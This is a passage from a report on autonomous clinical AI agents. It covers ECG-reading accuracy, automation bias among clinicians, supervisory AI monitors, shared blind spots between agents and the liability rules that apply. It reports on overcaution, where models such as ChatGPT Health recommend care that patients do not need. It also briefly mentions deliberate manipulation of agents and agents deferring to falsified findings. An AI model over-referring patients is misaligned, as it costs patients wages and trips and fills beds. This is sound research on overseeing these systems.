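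An update can introduce a flaw just as quickly. Many agents run on another company's language model, and that company may change the model without the agent's maker having asked for it. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 versions on 45 cases, ten times each, and found no overall gain in accuracy from newer releases. But the kind of error changed a lot:

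| Model | Too urgent, out of 450 answers | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high, tested April 2025 | 96 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested January 2026 | 216 | 1 |

If a clinic's agent had moved from the older model to the newer one, it would have told far fewer patients to wait when they needed care. It would also have sent more than twice as many patients as before for care they did not need. This change might have happened overnight, without warning to the hospital that had to see them.

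People may also try to manipulate an agent deliberately, a risk that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has acknowledged for Doctronic.

### A heart attack mistaken for indigestion

In a hypothetical case, a 56-year-old man comes to the rural clinic with pressure in his chest. One of the arteries that supply his heart has closed. The nurse records an electrocardiogram on paper, photographs it and gives the photo to the agent.

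| Step | What goes wrong | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| History | He calls it indigestion, his wife agrees, and the agent does not ask whether he was sweating | A fixed list of chest-pain questions that the agent cannot skip |
| Recording | A loose electrode and a shadow on the photograph obscure part of the tracing | A separate quality check that makes the nurse repeat it |
| Reading | The language model calls the tracing normal | A program built to detect blocked heart arteries |
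| Handover | The part of the agent that judges urgency receives only the word "normal" | Passing on the image, its quality and the uncertainty of the reading |
| Decision | The agent recommends an antacid and a visit in two days | A rule that requires a repeat tracing and a blood test for heart damage |
| Follow-up | He gets worse that night, and nobody at the hospital answers | A second number and transport that the clinic has tested in advance |

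Any of the first five safeguards might have kept him at the clinic, but he would still have needed hospital care. The two cheapest, the fixed questions and the repeat tracing, don't require better AI.

The reading step has the best data. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) compared readers on 36 tracings, 24 of them from patients with a blocked heart artery. The table gives the majority decision of five readers for the doctors and of five attempts for the language models.

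| Reader | Blocked arteries found, out of 24 | False alarms, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts, a program built for this task | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency doctors in training | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |

ChatGPT found only three fewer blockages than the specialists, a gap that chance could explain. Doctors also often miss heart attacks on tracings. Akar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians recognised 65% of such tracings, and a national register in which 30% of patients with heart attacks had first received a different diagnosis in hospital. In a clinic without a doctor, the alternative may be a nurse who cannot read a tracing. In Kano, physicians found errors in most of the health workers' original care plans.

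A general-purpose model isn't a good choice for this task, even though the human record makes it look less alarming. Gemini's confidence averaged about 93% when it was wrong, so an agent that called for help only when unsure would usually not have called. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, tested five 2026 models on 13 tracings. The models correctly classified the part that matters most for detecting a heart attack only 20% to 42% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 62% of the time.

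A larger test of an older model supports the same conclusion. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, GPT-4o read 66% of 928 tracings correctly, while a program that called every patient healthy would have scored 74%. ChatGPT-5 did best among the public general-purpose models in *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, but did worse than experts. The agent should therefore send the tracing to a specialised program instead of reading it with the language model.

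### The harm of too much caution

The four false alarms among 12 tracings from Queen of Hearts, the specialised program, would matter much more in a busy clinic. If 1,000 people came with chest pain and 50 had a blocked artery, the program would find 48 of them and wrongly flag about 317 others, at the rates in that small study. The specialists would find 33 and wrongly flag about 79. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because all the patients in the study had seemed ill enough for emergency heart imaging, but many people could still make a long, expensive and unnecessary journey.

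A remote hospital that cannot open a blocked heart artery with a catheter may instead give a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding in the brain. An agent that mistakenly diagnosed a heart attack and ordered the drug could do as much harm as one that missed a real heart attack.

Milder overcaution is much more common. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home, although it sent none of them to an emergency department. Much of this came from missing information. It correctly advised about 66% of these patients to stay at home when it had test results and examination findings, but only about 5% when it did not. A few cheap tests in a rural clinic might therefore prevent many unnecessary journeys.

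Developers have an incentive to let agents refer too many patients, because missed emergencies attract more publicity than wasted trips. MIRA also admitted more patients than the doctors did. Needless care makes patients lose wages and undergo extra tests, and it fills beds that sicker people need. Someone who has twice travelled six hours to hear that nothing is wrong may also ignore the agent's third referral, even if that one is correct.

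## Whether clinicians or other software can supervise the agents

A second reader could stop many of these mistakes before they harmed anyone. This reader could be a doctor who approves every case, a remote doctor who reviews the cases later, a doctor who sees only a selection, or another AI system. Where doctors are scarce, the best choice depends on how many mistakes each arrangement stops per hour of a doctor's time.

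### The cost of review

Suppose agents handle 10,000 encounters a day in one region, and 1% of them (100) would end in an unsafe decision. If doctors spend three minutes reviewing every encounter, the work takes 500 hours a day, or more than 60 doctors working full time. If software flags a tenth of the encounters and doctors review only those, it takes 50 hours a day, or about six doctors. If the flagged cases include 80% of the unsafe decisions, doctors still miss 20 a day because they never review them.

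| Arrangement | Unsafe cases picked up, out of 100 | Doctor hours a day | If no doctor is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | 100 | 500 | Every patient waits |
| Delayed review by a remote doctor, before treatment | 100 | 500 | Every patient waits, but a doctor anywhere can clear the queue |
| Delayed review by a remote doctor, after treatment | 100, some of them too late | 500 | Treatment goes ahead and mistakes last longer |
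| Review of a flagged tenth | 80 | 50 | Flagged patients wait and the rest get treatment |
| Review of a random tenth | 10 | 50 | Treatment goes ahead and nobody notices if the agent gets worse |
| Supervisory agent alone, as accurate as the flags | 80 | 0 | Nothing changes, but nobody can release the cases it blocks |

Reading a random sample of unflagged cases protects few patients directly, but it can show what the flags miss. If doctors also read 100 of these cases a day, which takes five hours, they should come across one of the 20 hidden unsafe cases every four or five days.

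The table assumes that a doctor who sees an unsafe case recognises it. Experiments suggest that doctors often do not.

### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI-suggested rating. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

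Teaching doctors about AI does not solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT gave answers with serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version gave sound answers. Because both groups had ChatGPT, part of the difference may have come from good advice raising scores in one group rather than bad advice lowering them in the other.

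Explanations of a model's output do not reliably protect clinicians from its errors either. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Supporting evidence can even make a mistake harder to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with an assistant that cited medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers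 are small, but an agent that documents its decisions well could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

Other experiments found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings and led pathologists into error in 12 of those 120 (10%). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make these harmful reversals more common, but it was associated with larger errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result.

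Supervising a good agent may be harder than the task in these experiments because its errors are rarer. The mammography readers saw wrong suggestions in almost a third of cases. A doctor who approves all 10,000 encounters would see an unsafe one about every five hours, and it is difficult to stay alert for that long. Among the flagged cases, one in twelve or thirteen would be unsafe, or about one every 38 minutes.

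This changes the comparison between full and selective review. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who already had the right answer resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time. If reviewers caught the same share of unsafe cases, 35 a day would get past full review, and 48 would get through if doctors reviewed only the flagged tenth. The additional 450 hours of full review would stop 13 more unsafe cases, or about 35 hours for each. If the flags made doctors alert enough to catch 90% of the unsafe cases they saw, 28 would get through selective review. It would then be safer than full review and take a tenth of the time.

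### Reviewing an agent's plans later

A remote doctor can review a case after the patient's conversation has ended. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system. AMIE questioned the patient by text but was not supposed to give a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second program checked each message for such advice before it went out. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message with its proposed diagnosis and plan. An experienced primary care doctor read them later, made edits, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

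In 60 simulated cases with actors, the doctors sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, 93.3% of the time. Reviewing a case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. That would help in a city with a waiting list, but it is far too little for a country with one specialist per million people. Three minutes per case also looks optimistic. If a consultation takes 15 minutes, a review takes nine, and reviewing 10,000 encounters a day would take 1,500 hours daily.

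The doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in at most 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent physicians rated AMIE's unedited lists of possible diagnoses above those of two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. Some edits may still have made patients safer, since doctors often added advice to seek more urgent care and sometimes removed invented details. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians, because it did not reproduce the way they normally work.

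Still, the result fits a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes. Clinicians who worked with AI made better diagnoses than those who used conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A doctor's approval may therefore not make an agent's decision more accurate.

A reviewer also depends on the questions the agent asked. AMIE covered more of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important than either group of clinicians did, but still only 64% of them. A careful reviewer could notice what was missing and call the patient, but that would use up much of the time saved.

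In the AMIE study, patients received no advice until a doctor had approved it. Doctors can instead review decisions after treatment has started, as Utah plans for the later phases of its pilot. This spares the patient the wait, but the review can prevent harm only if it happens soon enough. A doctor who reads the case the next day can cancel a mistaken statin renewal in time, but would be too late to stop a clot-dissolving drug.

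### Whether supervisors lose their skills

Doctors who mostly approve an agent's work may get worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its mistakes or take over the cases it cannot handle. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and after that used it on some days and not on others.

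The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

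The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. The drop in adenoma detection remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. Something other than a loss of unaided skill may have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the finding as an early signal.

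A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

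The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be little help to a doctor who supervises an agent every day. A health system could have her see some patients without the agent to keep in practice, but doing this for half a day a week would take up a tenth of her working time.

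Finding polyps is also a different skill from judging a treatment plan, so neither study shows how quickly a supervisor would lose the ability to judge plans. A clinic that has never had a specialist has less expertise to lose, although its nurse might get worse at recognising which patients look ill enough to need hospital care.

### A second AI system

ARPA-H hopes that the supervisory agent in ADVOCATE, its heart-failure programme, will mean clinicians don't have to approve every output. The supervisor could send doubtful decisions to a clinician, and if the clinical agent's reasoning got worse, it could halt that agent and switch it to a safe mode. Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor will be harder to build than the clinical agent.

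Stanford University is building supervisory software with three stages, each using more computing power than the last. According to ARPA-H, the stages are an outlier filter, a rule-based screen, and an auditing agent that researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim.

Suppose the clinical agent proposes doubling a patient's water tablet because she has gained two kilograms. A filter of this kind could flag the new dose as unusual for someone like her. A rule could block the change if her last potassium result was too low or too old. The auditing agent could compare the claimed weight gain with the readings from her scales, and the proposed dose with the guideline. If the weight were wrong, a clinician could see which claim had failed and check that one instead of reading the whole record.

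Such a design is weakest against mistakes that look normal. An ordinary dose of a drug that the patient should have stopped taking last month might pass both the filter and the rules. If only suspicious cases go to the auditing agent, it would never examine this one.

ARPA-H's targets for the end of the second year are a serious error rate below 3% for the clinical agent and more than 95% accuracy for the supervising agent in judging it. If both agents only just meet these targets, and the supervisor is equally accurate on good and bad decisions, then in 10,000 encounters it would stop 285 of 300 serious errors and miss 15. It would also stop 485 sound decisions. Clinicians would need 38.5 hours to review the 770 stopped cases at three minutes each.

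That is less than a tenth of the time full review takes, and the supervisor also works at night. But if no clinician is free, all 770 patients have to wait, even though the agent's decision was right for most of them.

### Fixed rules

UpDoc, one of the companies building a clinical agent for ADVOCATE, uses a simpler kind of supervision, in which rules written by clinicians check each action the language model proposes against an approved protocol.

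The company already has a narrower product, UpDoc software for managing insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The consultancy Innolitics takes the clearance as a sign that the agency is comfortable with AI conversation built around a fixed core of rules. Several American health systems are using or preparing to use UpDoc's platform with physician oversight, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*.

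For insulin, a protocol might allow an increase of two units if the patient's morning blood sugar has been high for three days and never dangerously low. If the language model proposed an increase of ten, the rules would block it, regardless of the model's confidence or how hard the patient had pushed for it. Once clinicians have written and tested the rules, each check takes none of their time and can run when nobody is on call.

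Rules like these rely on the model to assess the patient correctly, and they have nothing to check if it proposes no action. For example, if the model recommends that a breathless patient wait until her next appointment, there is no prescription to check. Developers can partly fix this by adding rules that respond directly to the patient's readings, such as one that alerts a clinician whenever a patient gains two kilograms in three days. ARPA-H also requires the supervisory agent to assess the risk of inaction.

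Fixed rules suit heart failure and insulin treatment because much of the treatment consists of small steps specialists have already agreed on. The rules would be much less useful for a patient with an undiagnosed fever, since the protocol depends on the diagnosis.

### Shared blind spots

A supervisory agent is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Developers train most large language models on similar text from the internet, including the same textbooks and published cases. Both agents may therefore miss a disease that looks different in people this text rarely describes. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models from different companies confidently described images they had never received, which suggests that buying the supervisory model from another company may not prevent shared mistakes.

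The two systems may also read the same faulty record. The blogger hitdoc (2026), in *The Feed*, calls this "AI cannibalism": software writes the note and picks the diagnosis, and the supervisor then treats both as facts. If an AI-written note leaves out a patient's warfarin, a supervisor that reads only the note has no basis for flagging an antibiotic that interacts with it. The supervisor would be more likely to catch the omission if it also had the pharmacy record and a recording of the conversation.

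ARPA-H requires teams to train the supervisor independently of the clinical agent, partly to stop it from simply agreeing with the agent. This is a sensible precaution. In the pilot study *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, AI agents responded differently to false findings depending on where the findings supposedly came from. A supervisor might similarly give too much weight to a claim because it came from a clinical agent.

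To measure how often the clinical agent and its software supervisor get the same cases wrong, researchers could test both on 10,000 cases, with correct answers set by specialists who had not seen either system's output. Suppose each system gets 500 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 25 cases, and the supervisor would be right on 95% of the cases the clinical agent got wrong. If both were wrong on 200, the supervisor would be right on only 60% of those cases. If the agent made 300 serious errors a day, the supervisor would miss 120 of them at the 60% rate, compared with 15 at the 95% rate.

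Some shared errors are unavoidable because certain cases are hard for everyone. The researchers should have doctors answer the same cases and count how often they make the clinical agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent got 500 cases wrong, and doctors also got 80 of those wrong while the supervisor got 200 wrong. The difference of 120 cases would measure how much protection a health system loses by using software instead of a doctor.

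The test also needs to include mistakes that the clinical agent makes on its own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

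This is encouraging evidence that other models can help a doctor find a mistake, although the trial tested both cues together. But the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and all three models could give a green light to a mistake that language models tend to make on their own.

### When supervision cancels the gain in access

Suppose the region with 10,000 encounters a day can spare eight doctors, who provide about 60 hours of review a day in total. That is about 22 seconds per encounter. If the doctors had to approve every case and spent three minutes on each, they would get through 1,200 a day. That is still five times the 240 patients they could see themselves in 15-minute consultations, so even full review is better than having no agent. But the other 8,800 patients, almost nine-tenths of those the agents could serve, would have to wait.

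If a tenth of cases are flagged, reviewing them takes 50 hours, which the region's doctors can manage. However, flagged cases are likely to be the difficult ones. If each takes 15 minutes because the doctor has to call the patient, the 1,000 flagged cases need 250 hours, and about 760 of those patients get no review that day. The agents would still treat the 9,000 people whose cases weren't flagged, but many of those who most needed a doctor would have to wait.

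The region could flag fewer cases, but more unsafe ones would then go unreviewed. It would do better to decide in advance what happens to each kind of flagged case when no doctor answers. A patient with enough statins for another week can wait for a doctor. For a patient with a suspected heart attack, waiting is the most dangerous option, so the agent should arrange transport to hospital without approval.

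If a district has no doctor to review even the flagged cases, it can safely delegate to agents only the tasks for which such a fallback exists. An agent there could renew statins under fixed rules, but the woman with pneumonia who takes warfarin would still have to travel to the hospital.

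## Who is liable when no clinician made the decision

Suppose the man whose heart attack the agent mistook for indigestion survives with lasting heart failure and can no longer work. If a doctor in the United States had sent him home, he would sue the doctor, and the doctor's insurer would pay if he won. But at the rural clinic he saw only a nurse, who followed the agent's advice. He could bring claims against the clinic, the company that built the agent, the supplier of its language model, any physician whose name appears on its decisions, and the state that let it operate. The rules differ between states, but most of these claims would be harder to win than a claim against a doctor for the same mistake.

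### The nurse and the clinic

His simplest claim is negligence. He would have to prove that the clinic owed him a duty of care, did less than a reasonable clinic would have done, and so caused him an injury that money can compensate.

The nurse photographed a poor tracing and did not repeat it. If a reasonable nurse would have repeated it, she was negligent, and the clinic would have to pay under vicarious liability, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. But a court would compare her with other nurses, not with cardiologists. If few nurses could have read the tracing, she may have been right to follow the agent.

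The agent is not an employee, so the clinic is not automatically liable for its mistakes. A court could extend vicarious liability to software, but unless one does, the man must show that the clinic itself was careless. It may have bought the agent without testing it on photographs from its own camera, or never checked whether the hospital answered its phone at night. The unanswered phone is probably his best evidence, because a jury can understand it without knowing how the agent works.

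Causation is harder to prove because the artery had closed before he arrived. Under the traditional rule, he must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have prevented the lasting damage. If it would have done so in only 40% of patients like him, he would lose. If the agent made the same mistake with 1,000 such patients, about 400 would have lasting damage that prompt treatment would have prevented, but none of the 1,000 would win.

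Some states compensate patients for the lost chance instead, which would give each of the 1,000 patients 40% of their losses. That rule suits an agent used in many clinics much better, because the company's total payments would roughly match the harm done.

### The developer and the model supplier

Under strict product liability, the man would not have to prove that the developer was careless. He would have to show that the agent was defective when the developer supplied it and that the defect caused his injury. If he claimed that the design was defective, many courts would ask whether the developer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost.

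The patient has good evidence on that point. In the test of heart tracings described earlier, a specialised program found far more of the blocked arteries than two general-purpose language models did. His lawyer could argue that the developer should have sent the tracing to such a program. The developer could answer that the program also raised more false alarms than one of the models, and that emergency specialists missed a third of the blockages. The developer would therefore fare better in a comparison with doctors than in one with other software.

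To bring a product liability claim, a patient would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which strict liability does not apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead after the death of a 14-year-old user. The judge also let the user's mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict. The case did not concern medical care, but a patient could similarly argue that the supplier of an agent's language model is liable as the maker of a component.

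*Lowe v. Cerner*, a 2022 decision by a federal appeals court, is closer to medicine. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery when nurses did not monitor her oxygen continuously, and she blamed the design of the hospital's ordering software. The court revived her negligence claim against the software's maker. But a doctor had placed the monitoring order, so the case does not settle who is liable when software makes the decision.

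A model supplier has a stronger defence than the developer. It can argue that it sold a general-purpose model and that the developer chose to use it to read heart tracings. The contract may also help. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, for example, barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

The developer loses a defence when it removes the doctor. Makers of drugs and prescription devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, known in law as a learned intermediary. With no doctor involved, the developer would have to warn the nurse or the patient about the agent's weaknesses.

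FDA approval could also protect a developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices that reach the market through the easier clearance route generally don't get this protection, and an agent that has never gone through the FDA cannot use this defence.

### Proving what the software did

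The man would also have to show which step failed. The agent may have asked too few questions, accepted a bad photograph, misread the tracing or left out the uncertainty when it passed the result on. The company holds the logs and the model, and it may have updated the model several times before the case reaches court.

A language model can also give different answers to the same input, so rerunning it once proves little. An expert could run the original version on the same photograph a hundred times and count how often it called the tracing normal, but only if the company had kept that version and a court ordered access to it. If the experts cost $100,000 and the likely award is $150,000, a lawyer who is paid only after a win may refuse the case.

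In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep it available for review, which would help an injured patient a great deal. But the agreement also exempts the AI system from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. A state that authorises agents should require the company to preserve the logs and the version of the model, and to give patients a copy of their own record.

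### A physician in name only

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient must show that a professional relationship existed, and usually needs an expert from the same field to describe what a competent practitioner would have done. Software has no licence and belongs to no profession, so if no physician took part, there may be nobody to accuse of malpractice.

Doctronic deals with this by naming a physician on every renewal. Its terms treat each renewal as that physician's practice of medicine, even if she never reviewed it. If the rural agent worked the same way, the man could sue a doctor who had never heard of him. She might argue that she had approved a sound protocol and that the mistake came from software she couldn't check. A court would then have to decide whether agreeing to be named made her liable for the result.

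Utah has promised not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber, but she loses that protection if she deals directly with the patient or with another health care provider. This has some logic, because a doctor who telephones a patient is practising medicine herself. But it also gives doctors a reason to stay out of a case rather than call to check a worrying answer.

Older professional guidance does not cover her position well. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued its AI policy in 2024. Under that policy, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for "responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations", according to HealthITAnalytics' *Federation of State Medical Boards publishes AI governance best practices*. This standard makes sense for a doctor who reads a recommendation and decides what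 to do, but a named prescriber who never sees the case has no recommendation to respond to.

### The state that allowed it

The man's weakest claim is against the state. American states are immune from many lawsuits, usually including those over decisions to license or authorise something. Doctronic has also agreed to hold Utah's AI office and licensing division harmless, so the company would pay if a claim over its work succeeded against them.

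Utah could have done more for injured patients. Its AI law allows these agreements to include terms on restitution to users, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Doctronic's agreement preserves patients' right to sue but creates no compensation scheme. It requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum for insurance. A patient could therefore win a case and find that the company cannot pay.

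### What Doctronic changed

Doctronic's original terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months' fees. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello raised the disclaimers as an accountability problem in her commentary on the pilot, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

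In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed that the terms did not fit the pilot, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the other two to renewals.

By late June, Doctronic had removed the malpractice clause from its *Terms of Service* and exempted renewals in Utah from the cap. The table compares the original and current terms.

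| | Original terms | Utah renewals now | Free chatbot now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Company denies liability | Denial removed | Company says the chatbot does not practise medicine |
| Doctor–patient relationship | None | With the named physician | None |
| Limit on damages | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The limits of the applicable insurance | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |

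This is an improvement for patients who renew prescriptions, but the new limit could still leave some of them without full compensation. The terms do not state the amount of insurance, and the limit applies to the company's "aggregate liability". If the policy paid at most $3 million and one faulty update injured 30 people, they might have to split that amount and get $100,000 each. A court could refuse to enforce the limit, since the terms exempt from it any liability that the law does not allow a company to restrict.

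Patients also agree to take most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a jury, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days. They give up the right to join a class action, in which many people sue together. Losing that right matters more when the care comes from software than from a doctor, because an agent can make the same mistake with thousands of patients. Each patient would have to bring a separate case, and arbitration seldom produces a public ruling that the next patient can cite.

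The changes would not help the man with the heart attack if he had used Doctronic's free chatbot. The company still limits damages for that service to $200 or six months' fees, and forbids people to use it for chest pain. Someone who believes he has indigestion may not realise the rule applies to him.

### Insuring a mistake that repeats

Existing insurance may not cover an autonomous agent's mistake. A malpractice policy covers professional care by the people and practices it names, while policies for technology companies often exclude bodily injury. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A clinic that buys an agent should therefore check its own cover as well as the vendor's.

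Insurers also have little claims history to price from, and one software flaw can cause claims at many clinics at once. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of causing a serious claim in a given year. Their insurer can plan for about ten claims a year. Suppose instead that one agent works in 1,000 clinics and has a 1% chance each year of developing a flaw that injures one patient at each clinic. The average is still ten claims a year, but most years have none and a bad year has 1,000.

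If one flaw could lead to many claims, an insurer can cap the total it pays, but patients could then go uncompensated in the year when the most of them need the money. It could instead require the company to release updates to a few clinics first, which would limit the number of claims from one flaw and also protect patients.

### Who may authorise an agent in the United States

States decide who may practise medicine, and the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. An agent that diagnoses and prescribes is a medical device that also practises medicine. Even with FDA clearance, it would still need the legal right to prescribe, and a state licence would not show that the software works.

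State and federal rules overlap most clearly in prescribing. Federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by the state to prescribe them. Utah can waive its own rules but not this one, which is probably one reason a physician's name still matters on Doctronic's renewals. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if both the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

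At present, neither the FDA nor the state medical boards fully cover such agents. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, but that is not a finding that Doctronic's system is safe, and the agency could change its mind. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that, as the agency considers how to regulate generative AI devices, some lawyers question its authority over those that can do a doctor's work. The Federation of State Medical Boards has acknowledged that state boards have limited power to regulate AI as a device (FSMB, 2024). They can discipline physicians who use it, but that power covers very little when no physician makes the decision.

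In Utah, the AI office has filled the gap and can change or cancel the pilot, as the Utah Department of Commerce reminded the medical board in April. The Associated Press reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the refill programme. The office consulted doctors before the launch, but the people who can stop the pilot are not the best placed to notice a bad prescription.

Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence, while a national coalition is preparing bills for 2027 that would create schemes like Utah's, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). Some federal proposals would restrict states' power to regulate AI. If Congress passed one that covered medical practice, it could weaken state medical boards before any federal agency had taken over their work.

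Public Citizen has asked the federation to consider whether such systems amount to the unauthorised practice of medicine. In December 2026 the federation recommended tighter oversight and more accountability for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions. It wants standards like those for doctors, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). The recommendations have no force until individual boards adopt them, and a board may need new powers from its legislature to apply them to a software company.

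### Europe's new product law

The man would have a better claim in the European Union if the company had put the agent on the market after 9 December 2026, when the revised Product Liability Directive starts to apply. The directive defines software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. It holds the developer responsible for defects introduced by an update. It also covers component makers, so the patient could pursue the model supplier if the model was defective.

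He would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided he shows that the defect or the link is likely. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability, so a $200 cap would have no effect.

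Under the directive, a developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. Claims against a nurse or a clinic for carelessness still depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. National law also determines who may prescribe, and getting software approved as a medical device does not give a company that right.

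The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is meant to prevent injuries more than to compensate for them. It treats most AI medical devices that need outside approval as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it, though oversight does not necessarily mean approving each case. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has moved to postpone them to August 2028. Patients may therefore, for a time, have stronger rights to compensation for an injury than to the safeguards that would prevent it.

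### Kenya and Uganda

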